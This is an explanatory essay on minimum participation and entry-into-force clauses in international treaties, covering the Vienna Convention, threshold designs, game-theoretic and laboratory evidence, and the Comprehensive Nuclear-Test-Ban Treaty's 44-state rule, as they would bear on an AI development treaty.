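# Minimum participation and entry-into-force clauses in technology treaties, and how one would work for AI

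## What an entry-into-force clause does

An entry-into-force clause sets when, and on what conditions, a treaty becomes legally binding. The Paris Agreement on climate change entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after governments adopted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Much of this difference is due to politics, but some is due to how the clauses were drafted. Many different combinations of states could have brought the Paris Agreement into force, while the test ban cannot take effect until all 44 states named in the treaty have ratified it.

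Economists and political scientists call a condition of this kind a minimum participation clause. It keeps a treaty from taking effect until a stated set or number of participants has joined. The drafters of a treaty to restrict AI development, for example by capping the computation a developer may use to train a model, would also have to decide who must join before the treaty binds anyone.

### From an agreed text to a binding one

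The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs how states make, apply and end treaties. Under its rules, negotiation ends with adoption, which settles the treaty's wording but does not commit any state to carry it out. Adoption at an international conference requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

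The text then opens for signature. For most multilateral treaties, signing does not yet express a state's consent to be bound. Lawyers call this a simple signature, whereas the rarer definitive signature commits a state with no further step. Both terms appear in *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a drafting handbook by the UN office that looks after more than 500 treaties for the Secretary-General.

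A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it, usually after a parliament or other domestic body has agreed. Acceptance and approval are other names for the same act, and a state that never signed the treaty can consent by accession. The state then deposits a formal document, its instrument of ratification, with the depositary, the state or organisation that has custody of the treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, consent takes effect on deposit, so the depositary counts deposited instruments rather than signatures or parliamentary votes.

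A treaty rarely enters into force on the day it reaches its threshold. Drafters usually add a wait of between thirty days and twelve months, which gives governments time to pass the laws they need and the depositary time to notify everyone. The wait in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is 180 days. For a state that ratifies after a treaty is in force, the treaty generally takes effect after a similar wait.

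Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date its text provides. If the text is silent and the negotiators have agreed nothing else, the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented. Any state that helped to draw up and adopt the text can then block the treaty by doing nothing. According to the United Nations handbook, this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get. Article 24 also provides that clauses on ratification, entry into force and the depositary's functions apply from the moment the text is adopted, so they have legal effect before the rest of the treaty does.

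Until a treaty enters into force, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed it to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, unless the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty while it waits, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". This duty is much more limited than compliance. A signatory to a treaty on surrendering a stockpile need not surrender it yet, but selling it to a country outside the treaty would probably breach Article 18. The Convention sets no time limit for undue delay, so after a wait as long as the test ban treaty's, it is debatable how far ratifiers are still bound. Under Article 25, states can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

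### Counting states, naming them, or measuring a share

The simplest threshold is a number of ratifications. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) was to enter into force ninety days after "the deposit of the fortieth instrument of ratification" or its equivalent. A 1956 convention on slavery needed only two states, while the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Anyone can check whether the number has been reached, and no single state can block entry into force unless every eligible state must ratify. But a very small state counts as much as a very large one, so a treaty can reach forty ratifications without any of the countries whose conduct prompted it.

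Drafters can instead name the states that must ratify, or describe a category they must belong to. The test ban cannot enter into force until it is ratified "by all States listed in Annex 2", which names 44 states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear reactors. Categories are often geographical. The agreement that set up the University for Peace (1982), for example, could not enter into force until ten states from more than one continent had joined.

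A threshold can also measure a share of some covered quantity, such as emissions or trade. The terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group (1989) required acceptance by "States together accounting for at least 80 percent of trade in copper", with no minimum number of states. If the threshold is a share *s* of the total, any state that holds more than 1 − *s* can block the treaty alone, even if the text gives it no explicit veto. Under the copper clause, a state with more than a fifth of the trade could do this.

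Many clauses combine these methods. The following come from treaties that the United Nations reprints in its handbook.

| Treaty | Number of states | Named states or category | Share of a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco Control Convention (2003) | 40 | none | none |
| Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | none | all 44 in Annex 2 | none |
| Copper Study Group (1989) | none | none | 80% of copper trade |
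| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 11 | none | two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the controlled substances |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate (1997) | 55 | must include industrialised ("Annex I") parties | 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
| European air-pollution monitoring protocol (1984) | 19 | within the programme's European area | over 40% of UN assessment rates |
| International Cocoa Agreement (2001) | 5 exporters | exporters and importers separately | 80% of listed exports, 60% of listed imports |

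The details of a combined clause can matter as much as its numerical thresholds. Canada and the United States both deposited instruments for the 1984 monitoring protocol before it started, but neither counted towards the nineteen because they lay outside the European area. The Montreal Protocol's threshold depended on "estimated global consumption", which the text did not define, and the Secretary-General announced entry into force only after information from the parties had confirmed that the ratifiers held a large enough share. Kyoto's drafters avoided this problem by defining the total in the clause itself as the figures that the industrialised parties had reported by the day the protocol was adopted.

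A threshold can also delay just one part of a treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) entered into force separately from its procedure for one state to complain about another, which needed ten states to declare that they accepted it.

### What the clause is for

One purpose of an entry-into-force clause is to reassure a state that may be willing to restrain itself if its rivals do the same but unwilling to go first. *Reaching for the Threshold* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) classes minimum participation rules as provision-point mechanisms, a term from the study of public goods for arrangements in which a project goes ahead only if pledges reach a set level. Ratification works like such a pledge because the state consents now but takes on the treaty's obligations only if enough others consent too.

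The same clause can, in theory, deter free riding. Suppose ten identical states consider a treaty under which each member spends 3 units on a cut in pollution, and each cut is worth 1 unit to each of the ten states. A state that cuts alone loses 2. If six join, each member gains 3 (six units of benefit less its own cost) and each outsider gains 6. Without a threshold, any of the six would do better to leave, because it would still gain 5 from the others' cuts. If the treaty needs six members to enter into force, a state that leaves the group of six gets nothing, because the treaty never starts. Each of the six is therefore pivotal and prefers to ratify.

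The threat to abandon the treaty if one state stays out may not be credible. In the example, five states that went ahead without the sixth would still gain 2 each, so they have reason to draft a new treaty with a lower threshold. A state that foresees this can stay out and still benefit from the others' treaty. The IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research, concluded in its Third Assessment Report that the threat is not credible in the vast majority of cases. It added that the number of parties usually ends up above the minimum. The clause gives those extra states no incentive to join, since in the example a seventh state would fall from 6 to 4 by ratifying once the treaty has started. The panel suggested that these clauses may serve more to co-ordinate states than to give them an incentive to join. This implies that they are better at assuring states that others will join than at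 deterring them from staying out.

The models behind that conclusion date from 1993 and 1994 and concern pollution, where a smaller group can still gain from acting. The threat not to go ahead looks much stronger when restraint without a particular rival is worse than no treaty, as it may be with weapons, because the remaining states would then refuse out of self-interest.

A third use is to make sure that the treaty is large enough to function. According to the United Nations, some environmental and disarmament treaties require particular categories of state so that those with significant interests, the main funders and those crucial to implementation are parties from the outset. A 1991 European agreement on combined transport required eight ratifications, and its lines had to link at least four of the ratifying states without a break. Other clauses are meant to secure enough money. The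 statutes of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (1983) required 24 states, which then had to satisfy themselves that the funds were sufficient before notifying the depositary that the statutes should enter into force. Similarly, the draft clause for a planned advisory centre in *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), combines a minimum number of instruments with a minimum total of contributions.

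The clause's remaining function is to give some states a veto, which negotiators may want even when it makes the treaty less likely to take effect. A state that doubts a treaty may prefer a clause that makes its own ratification necessary, and one that fears being bound while a rival stays free may insist that the rival's ratification be required. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, describes the negotiation of the clause as a tool for making a treaty easier or harder to bring into force. It cites a 2009 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in which Rebecca Johnson found that officials often consider the threshold in domestic ratification debates when deciding whether to join. A weak threshold can therefore discourage ratification, as a strict one can.

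A clause that requires specific categories of state to join gives those states a veto. According to the United Nations handbook, such a requirement normally delays entry into force. Commodity agreements, for example, set separate thresholds for exporters and importers to ensure that enough of each joined. Of the six International Cocoa Agreements concluded between 1972 and 2001, five had not definitively entered into force by 2003. Governments often bring such agreements into force provisionally instead.

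### How common the clauses are

Most treaties require a minimum number of states to consent before they enter into force, according to the United Nations. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), an experimental study of how groups choose such thresholds, reports that "almost all" environmental treaties have one, but also that little was known about whether the clauses help states to co-operate. Their frequency is weak evidence that they work, because drafters copy earlier treaties, and a low threshold such as twenty or thirty states may do little more than keep a treaty from starting with a handful of members.

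Some thresholds require ratification by particular states or groups, and the evidence on these is thin. Diallo coded 74 multilateral treaties (21 on human rights, 21 on the environment, 20 on security and 12 on economics) according to whether they needed only a number of ratifications or also needed specified states, regions or economic groups. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had the additional requirement. Diallo had expected human rights treaties to be among the strictest, and suggested that they have low thresholds because they are meant to spread standards, which become law sooner when fewer ratifications are needed. The sample is small and comes from an undergraduate paper, so the result is suggestive at most, but the explanation is plausible. A government gains little by waiting for its neighbours before it bans torture, but it may lose a great deal if it gives up a weapon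 or an industry before they do.

### Starting and continuing

An entry-into-force clause sets the condition for a treaty to start, but it doesn't govern whether the treaty continues unless the drafters add a provision for that. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer parties than it needed to start. A treaty that required forty ratifications can therefore continue with twenty parties. States that joined because a rival had joined can find themselves still bound after the rival leaves, and must then rely on whatever right of withdrawal the text gives them. Few treaties set a minimum number of parties for staying in force, but the Genocide Convention of 1948 ceases to be in force if denunciations leave it with fewer than sixteen.

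## Deciding how high to set the threshold

A treaty with a low threshold can end up binding only a few states while the rest carry on as before, but a higher threshold makes it more likely that the treaty never takes effect. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind. Most of their models begin by assuming that all states are identical, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

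### Ten states and no clause

Suppose restraint costs each of the ten identical states 3.5 instead of 3, while one state's restraint is still worth 1 to each of the ten, itself included. A treaty with *k* members then gives each member *k* − 3.5 and each outsider *k*. Each member would lose 0.5 in a treaty of three and gain 0.5 in a treaty of four, so four is the smallest membership that benefits its members.

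Without a clause, membership also stops at four. A fifth state would gain 1.5 as a member, less than the 4 it gains as an outsider. None of the four wants to leave either, because the other three would then lose by continuing their restraint and would give it up, leaving the deserter with nothing. Economists call a membership stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, a test they borrowed from the study of cartels (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, 2010). The four members and six outsiders gain 26 in total, whereas if all ten joined, they would gain 65.

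The classic statement of this pessimism is Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which studies treaties that no outside body can enforce. One of its models determines the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders together. The other treats the treaty as a repeated game and allows only "renegotiation-proof" agreements, which rest on threats that the members would not later agree to drop. In both models, treaties do little to improve on the outcome without co-operation when many countries share the resource. The ten-state example helps explain why. The smallest worthwhile membership depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, not on the number of states, so it would still be four with a hundred identical states. Those four would secure about 4% of the possible gain, compared with 40% when there are ten states.

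In this model, making restraint more valuable can shrink the treaty. If one state's restraint were worth 2 to every state, two members would be enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and a third state would gain more by staying out than by joining, so membership would fall from four to two.

Real co-operation may not be this fragile. Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, ran a laboratory experiment in which coalitions grew when the benefits were higher, contrary to the theory. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, noted that the standard model cannot explain treaties with high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol, and listed the minimum participation clause among the changes to the model that might explain them.

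### Adding a threshold

Now suppose the treaty starts only when all ten states have ratified. Every state is then pivotal, as each of the six needed states was in the first example, and each gains 6.5 by ratifying and nothing by refusing.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, studied why states that would like to free ride agree to such a clause by making the choice of threshold part of the game. In their model, states adopt a binding threshold and form a treaty that covers some but not all of them. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, give a reason why a self-interested state would vote for a high threshold. When it votes, it does not know whether it will be a member or an outsider. If every state has the same chance of being a member, then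 in the ten-state example a threshold of *t* is worth 0.65 × *t* to each on average. That is 2.6 at a threshold of four and 6.5 at ten, so all ten vote for ten.

The states are unanimous only because they don't know what role each will have. A state that is sure it can be the one outsider prefers a threshold of nine, because it then gains 9 instead of 6.5. In real negotiations, governments often have a fair idea of which states are reluctant, and the reluctant states know it too. When governments argue over the last place or two in the threshold, they may therefore be arguing over who gets to stay out.

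### Whether the others would refuse to start

The threat not to start is as doubtful here as it was with a threshold of six. If nine have ratified and one refuses, the nine would each gain 5.5 by dropping the clause and starting anyway. The holdout would then gain 9, more than the 6.5 it would get as a member. Carrying out the threat would mean the nine giving up 49.5 between them to punish one state.

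Lowering the threshold to nine does not solve the problem. Each of the nine is then pivotal under the new clause and can hold out in the same way, expecting the other eight to go ahead for 4.5 each. The threshold can then fall from eight to seven, and so on down to four. At four, the threat not to proceed is credible, because three states would lose by continuing. If every state expects every clause to be rewritten, the treaty ends up with the four members it would have had without a clause.

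But rewriting a clause takes time and effort, and a holdout cannot be certain that the others will do it. Once the other nine have joined, ratifying guarantees a state 6.5, while refusing gives it 9 if the others go ahead without it and nothing if they don't. Refusing is the better choice only if the state thinks the others are more than 6.5/9, or about 72%, likely to go ahead. The table repeats the calculation for lower thresholds, assuming that no outsider takes the refuser's place.

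| Threshold | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each remaining state if they start without one member | Chance of this above which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 17% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 3.5 | 64% |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 5.5 | 72% |

A higher threshold gives a state more to lose if its refusal stops the treaty, so refusing is a worse bet at any given level of doubt about whether the others would go ahead without it. But a higher threshold also gives the others more reason to start without the refuser, which makes refusing a better bet. Which effect is stronger depends on how hard it is to change the clause. Because the clause already has legal effect, nine ratifiers that fall short of the threshold cannot simply announce that the treaty is in force. They have to agree on a new instrument,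 and any of them can hold out in that second round. Making the threshold easy to lower helps if a ratification fails by accident, but it weakens the pressure on a state that is refusing on purpose.

A threshold below full participation creates a further complication, because an outsider can replace a member that drops out. If a treaty needs six of ten states, no particular state is essential at the start, and each would like to be one of the four that stay out. A state can secure such a place by refusing early and publicly, so that the others have to fill the quota. McEvoy, in *Not It* (2010), found that laboratory subjects were more likely to rush to opt out of a coalition when free riding was more profitable. A threshold of ten removes this race, because every state must join for the treaty to take effect.

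Drafters can also try to change the payoffs, for example with trade restrictions on countries that stay out. However, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautioned that strong restrictions may also lack credibility.

### Unequal states and failed ratifications

Identical states all gain from a treaty that includes everyone, but real states differ, and some may not gain. Suppose that one of the ten gains only 0.3 from each state's restraint. With all ten in the treaty, it would gain 3 and lose 3.5, so it would refuse to join even if its refusal kept the treaty from taking effect. A threshold of ten then leaves the other nine with nothing, although a treaty among those nine would have given them 5.5 each.

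The nine could instead pay the reluctant state to join, since its restraint is worth 1 to each of them, or 9 in all. If the threshold is ten, the state loses 0.5 by joining and gets nothing by staying out, so a payment slightly above 0.5 is enough. If the threshold is nine and the treaty would start without it, the state gains 2.7 by staying out, so it will ask for more than 3.2 to join. A high threshold therefore reduces the payment needed, as long as the others' threat is believable. But if the negotiators have nothing to pay with, or cannot tell which state is reluctant, the same threshold can prevent the treaty from taking effect.

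*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) contrasts the thresholds that unequal countries would choose for themselves with a requirement of full participation, which would be efficient in its model. Harstad's *Flexible Integration*, which deals with inequality among members of the European Union, compares rigid co-operation, where all members act together or not at all, with flexible co-operation, where some may opt out. Flexible co-operation does better when members differ a lot and each one's conduct has little effect on the others. The best arrangement that treats all members alike combines a threshold for minimum participation with a threshold for making participation mandatory. A treaty among sovereign states can include the first, but it usually has no way to impose the second.

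A state may also fail to ratify unintentionally, because its government signs in good faith and then loses an election or a vote in parliament. Suppose each of the ten states has a 95% chance of completing ratification, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten ratify is only 60%, but the chance is 91% for at least nine and 99% for at least eight. With forty states, a requirement of all forty would be met 13% of the time, and a requirement of thirty-six 95% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because one large state's refusal can persuade others to wait, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Requiring the last few ratifications adds far more delay and risk of failure than requiring most of them.

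In the ten-state example, lowering the threshold from ten to nine would raise the average expected gain from 3.9 to 5.7 per state if failures were purely accidental. But a state could also take advantage of the lower threshold to free ride, leaving no margin for accidents among the other nine. A drafter who allows a margin therefore needs some idea of whether the states likely to be absent would be so by accident or by choice.

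The size of that margin may matter less than expected. *Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) found that the best ratification level for a greenhouse-gas treaty changes fairly little with the number of countries or with how the benefits are spread among them, which suggests that drafters do not need precise estimates of either. It also found that a large number of countries may make a treaty more likely to take effect. This does not directly contradict Barrett's result, which concerns how much better off a treaty without a minimum participation clause leaves its members and outsiders.

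### When one outsider can undo everyone's restraint

In the examples so far, the benefits are additive, meaning that each state's restraint adds the same amount whatever the others do, as when countries cut greenhouse gases. In other problems, the benefit depends on the state that does least. Smallpox eradication worked like this, because the disease could have spread again from any country where it survived. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and it needs a quite different threshold.

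Suppose each of the ten states gains 10 if all ten show restraint, and nothing if even one does not. Each state still gives up 3.5 by showing restraint, so if everyone joins, each gains a net 6.5, as before. If nine ratify and one refuses, each of the nine would lose 3.5 by going ahead, so they won't. Their threat not to proceed without the holdout is therefore believable, and the holdout gains nothing by staying out.

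Mistrust can still prevent co-operation. Suppose there is no clause, and a government thinks each of the other nine states is 85% likely to show restraint. The chance that all nine do is 23%, so restraint brings an expected benefit of 2.3 at a cost of 3.5. The government decides against restraint even though each of the others is probably willing, and the others can reason the same way. A threshold of ten removes the risk, since a state that ratifies first does not have to show restraint until the last one has joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* describes uncertainty about whether other states are willing to co-operate as a frequent obstacle to collective action.

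Experimenters study the same difficulty with the minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone receives. Larger groups typically settle on lower effort, and groups of three co-ordinate more easily than groups of six. This is a reason to require as few states as the problem allows. A weakest-link treaty needs every state whose conduct could spoil the result, but requiring any other state only adds delay.

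Many problems lie between the two types. If the benefit of 10 arrives once eight of the ten states show restraint, a threshold of eight is believable, because seven states would lose by starting without the eighth. Rivalry has a similar effect. In the additive example, suppose each outsider also reduces each member's payoff by 2, because it gains an advantage over them. Seven members would then lose 2.5 each and eight would gain 0.5 each, so the smallest worthwhile membership rises from four to eight. A threshold of ten would still be open to challenge, since nine states would gain 3.5 each by going ahead without the tenth, but the unwinding would stop much sooner than in the pollution case.

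The drafter should therefore look for the smallest group that would rather have the treaty than not. A lower threshold would let the treaty start with members it harms. As the threshold rises above that size, the threat not to bring the treaty into force becomes weaker, and the drafter relies more on the clause being hard to change. For AI, the size of that group depends largely on whether a single developer outside the treaty could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

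### Thresholds in the laboratory

Experiments provide some evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In the usual design, each member of a group receives some money and chooses between keeping it and paying into an account that benefits everyone.

Dannenberg and colleagues found that a coalition with no participation threshold did not raise average contributions. They put 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten for ten paid rounds. Each student could contribute 0 to 100 tokens. Pure self-interest would lead each student to give 5, and full co-operation would mean 50. Students who simply chose their own contributions gave 12.3 on average. When they could join a coalition whose members had to contribute the amount that was best for the members jointly, the average was 12.1. About 3.5 of the ten students joined, close to the predicted three.

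The same experiment tested whether a weaker treaty attracts more members. In this game each extra token costs more than the last. If members have to take account of only a share *α* of their joint benefit, the largest stable membership is (2 + √(3 − 2*α*))/*α*, rounded down. This is three when *α* is 1 and six when *α* is 0.5. Halving *α* should therefore have doubled membership, but membership fell slightly, to 3.22, and the average contribution fell to 8.5. Membership did grow, to 5.07, when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, but larger coalitions then agreed on less demanding terms relative to what would have been best for them. The highest contributions, 22.1 on average, came from groups in which everyone had to take part in setting the minimum. A later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public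 Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), concluded that voluntary coalitions do less for co-operation than compulsory participation. States cannot compel each other to take part, and the nearest substitute is a threshold that requires all of them to join.

McEvoy and colleagues tested thresholds in an experiment with 72 subjects, who played in fixed groups of six for twenty rounds. In each round, the group first voted on how many members a coalition needed. Subjects could see how the others were voting, and the most popular number won. They then decided one by one whether to join, while the screen showed how many others had joined or refused. If enough joined, each member paid 10 points, and each payment gave every subject in the group 4.5 points. If too few joined, nobody paid.

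In half the groups, every extra payment brought the same benefit, so it was best for all six to join. In the other half, payments after the third added no benefit, so it was best for three to join and three to free ride. Each of the three members then earned 13.5 points and each free rider 23.5, compared with 10 if no coalition formed. Self-interested players should vote for a threshold of six in the first version and three in the second, and the coalition should form every time.

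| Result | Best for six to join | Best for three to join |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best threshold | 61% | 43% (another 27% for six) |
| Rounds in which the group chose it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Rounds in which that coalition then formed | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds in which any coalition formed | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Share of the maximum possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Requiring everyone to join worked very well when everyone was needed. Earnings were higher than in earlier coalition experiments without a threshold, where efficiency ranged from 22% to about 60%, although those experiments also differed in other ways. Lower thresholds did worse, even in the version where all six members were needed. Groups that required five members reached that number in 11 of 14 rounds, and groups that required four did so in only 3 of 8. These counts are small, and the groups that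 picked low thresholds may have been less co-operative to begin with, but the results don't support the idea that a threshold is easier to reach when it requires fewer people.

The failures in the second version are harder to explain by self-interest. The three-member coalition failed 31 times after the group had chosen it. In 29 of those cases the subject who blocked it had voted for a threshold of three or more, and in 18 for exactly three. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. A member of a three-person coalition earns 3.5 points more than with no coalition, but each of the three free riders earns 10 more than she does. Averaged over the five other players, the gap is 6 points. She would rather have no coalition if she gives each point of that gap more than about 0.58 of the weight she gives a point of her own. In the research from which the experimenters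 took their model of fairness, at least 40% of people had a weight above 0.5, so such behaviour should not be rare.

Because the groups stayed together, a subject might instead have blocked a coalition to teach the others not to free ride. In a later version of the experiment, published in 2015, the experimenters reshuffled the groups between rounds, which removes most of the reason to do this, but subjects still often blocked profitable coalitions. The fairness explanation looks plausible, and it suggests that a government may reject a treaty that is good for it because the treaty lets a rival free ride. McEvoy and colleagues think some environmental treaties may have inefficiently high thresholds for this reason.

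In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players instead decided first whether to join, and the members then voted on whether to commit themselves to contribute. Institutions formed and raised both co-operation and group earnings, but not reliably. Here too, players who cared about fairness were unwilling to commit themselves while others stayed outside.

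More recent work makes it doubtful that results from small groups carry over to large ones. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) compared groups of four, eight and twelve while holding an institution's profitability constant. Institutions almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve. The larger groups wanted the same kinds of institution as the small ones, but the voting rule kept partial institutions from forming, and players who had stayed out were more reluctant to join one that included everyone. Success in groups of six is therefore weak evidence about a treaty that needs forty ratifications, though it may be better evidence about one that depends on a handful of states. The study does not show that thresholds fail in large groups, because its game did not use a participation threshold of the kind that McEvoy and colleagues tested.

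### From students to governments

Laboratory experiments can show whether people understand a threshold and respond to being pivotal, because the experimenter controls the payoffs and can change one feature at a time. The 82 coalitions out of 86 are good evidence that people do both. The blocked coalitions are evidence that money does not fully explain who joins.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the credibility problem. In the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, the software blocked any coalition that missed its threshold from forming in that round, and the remaining players could not rewrite the rule and go ahead. Nine governments facing a holdout could rewrite theirs, so the results show how well a threshold works when the threat not to proceed is certain to be carried out.

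The experiments have other limits. Members paid automatically once a coalition formed, whereas a state can ratify and then cheat. The subjects knew every payoff exactly, and even in the sessions with unequal benefits the difference was small (5 points per payment for some and 4 for others). The 240 rounds came from only twelve groups, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The stakes were also small, with the average student in the Magdeburg experiment earning €10.68 from the games. Larger stakes might make a government less willing to give up a good treaty out of resentment, or more alarmed at a rival's advantage.

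Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to the international climate negotiations instead of students. Delegates know the politics that students do not, but they give their own views, and a delegate who favours a high threshold does not decide whether the parliament at home will ratify.

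## Naming the states that must ratify

A high threshold does not guarantee that the states whose conduct matters most will ratify. Drafters can instead name particular states as required ratifiers, as in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). After thirty years, the CTBT is still not in force, although 179 states have ratified it, more than enough for almost any other treaty.

### How 44 states came to be on the list

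Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body that decides by consensus. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed out of that treaty and either had nuclear weapons or could make them. A test ban would constrain these eight states more than any others, and governments disagreed about whether it should take effect before all eight had joined.

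Britain, China and Russia insisted that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty should not enter into force until India, Israel and Pakistan had ratified it, because they did not want to give up testing for good while those three remained free to test. Pakistan wanted India bound and Egypt wanted Israel bound, so both favoured a strict rule. The United States would accept a less demanding one. Negotiators discussed requiring a set number of ratifications from any states, requiring that number to include the five nuclear-weapon states, and holding a conference that could waive the requirement if some states held out.

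Naming India, Israel and Pakistan alone would have been provocative, so the drafters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty looked for a neutral description that covered them. They first tried the states that were to host important parts of the treaty's monitoring network. In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign and withdrew its stations from the plan, which took it out of that category. The drafters then turned to nuclear reactors. Annex 2 lists the states that were members of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, formally took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in either of two International Atomic Energy Agency tables, one of power reactors and one of research reactors. The 18 June date brought in Israel and North Korea, which were among 23 new members the Conference had admitted the day before.

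A definition like this is easy to apply, since anyone can look up a published table. But the drafters had to include 44 states to reach the few they were worried about. Peru and Bangladesh are on the list because they had research reactors, and most of the 44 had already promised, as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to acquire any nuclear explosive. The drafters also froze the list in 1996, so it omits the United Arab Emirates, which has since built four power reactors.

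India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954, but it objected that this treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also objected that the advanced nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists both complaints among the points still in dispute that summer, along with the danger that the 44-state rule posed to the treaty. India also regarded the rule as coercive. It had announced that it would not join, so the clause made it responsible for blocking everyone else. Article XIV also allows the ratifiers to meet and decide on lawful measures to speed up ratification, which India took as a possible threat of sanctions.

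India used the consensus rule in Geneva to block the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. India could still keep the treaty from entering into force, because 44 named states, including India, must all ratify it, and any one of them can block it by refusing.

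### Thirty years of ratifications

The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, reports 187 signatures and 178 ratifications as of September 2025, including ratifications by 35 of the 44 listed states that must ratify. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 raised the totals to 188 and 179, but Tonga is not on the list. The declaration also gives the date on which each listed state ratified.

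| Period | Listed states that ratified | Total out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 13, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan | 13 |
| 1999 | 13, including Italy, South Africa and South Korea | 26 |
| 2000–2001 | Bangladesh, Chile, Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine | 31 |
| 2003–2012 | Algeria, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Viet Nam, Colombia, Indonesia | 36 |
| 2023 | Russia withdraws its ratification | 35 |

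Twenty-six of the listed states had ratified the treaty before the US Senate rejected it by a wide margin in October 1999. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010), opponents argued that nobody could verify the ban and that the United States could not maintain its weapons without testing. Ten more listed states have ratified since the vote, most recently Indonesia in February 2012.

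Nine are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

### Why the holdouts wait for one another

Several of the nine have tied their decisions to those of other states. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged in 2010 that China was very likely to ratify after the United States did. India's prime minister had suggested that US ratification would lead to progress in India, and Pakistan had promised to sign once India had. Egypt and Israel linked the treaty to peace in the Middle East, and the Center expected Iran's decision to depend largely on the region's security.

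These links were still visible in 2025. At that year's conference on the treaty, Egypt argued that it made no sense to call for the test ban without also addressing the states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Bjertén 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*). Israel said its decision would depend on the regional situation and on a robust verification system in the Middle East, and accused Iran of blocking inspections. Iran replied that Israel's own arsenal was the main obstacle to a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

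The treaty binds no state until all nine have ratified, so fear of being bound alone cannot explain the delay. A government may still worry about the political embarrassment of testing after it has ratified.

Bargaining explains more of the failure to ratify. A state that withholds ratification keeps something to trade, as Egypt does with its demands about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the laboratory games, a player who refused to join a coalition that needed everyone could see that she had stopped it. But the test ban still lacks nine required ratifications, so a government that refuses can correctly argue that its own ratification would not bring the treaty into force.

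Because these states' decisions are linked, US ratification could lead China, and perhaps India and Pakistan, to ratify. North Korea would still be outside the treaty, and in 2010 the centre already found it hard to see when or even whether it would join.

### Russia's withdrawal and the dispute over new tests

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023. It wanted to be on the same footing as the United States, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем*, an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. The first Trump administration had announced that it would not seek ratification. The Biden administration changed that policy on paper, but the United States still did not ratify.

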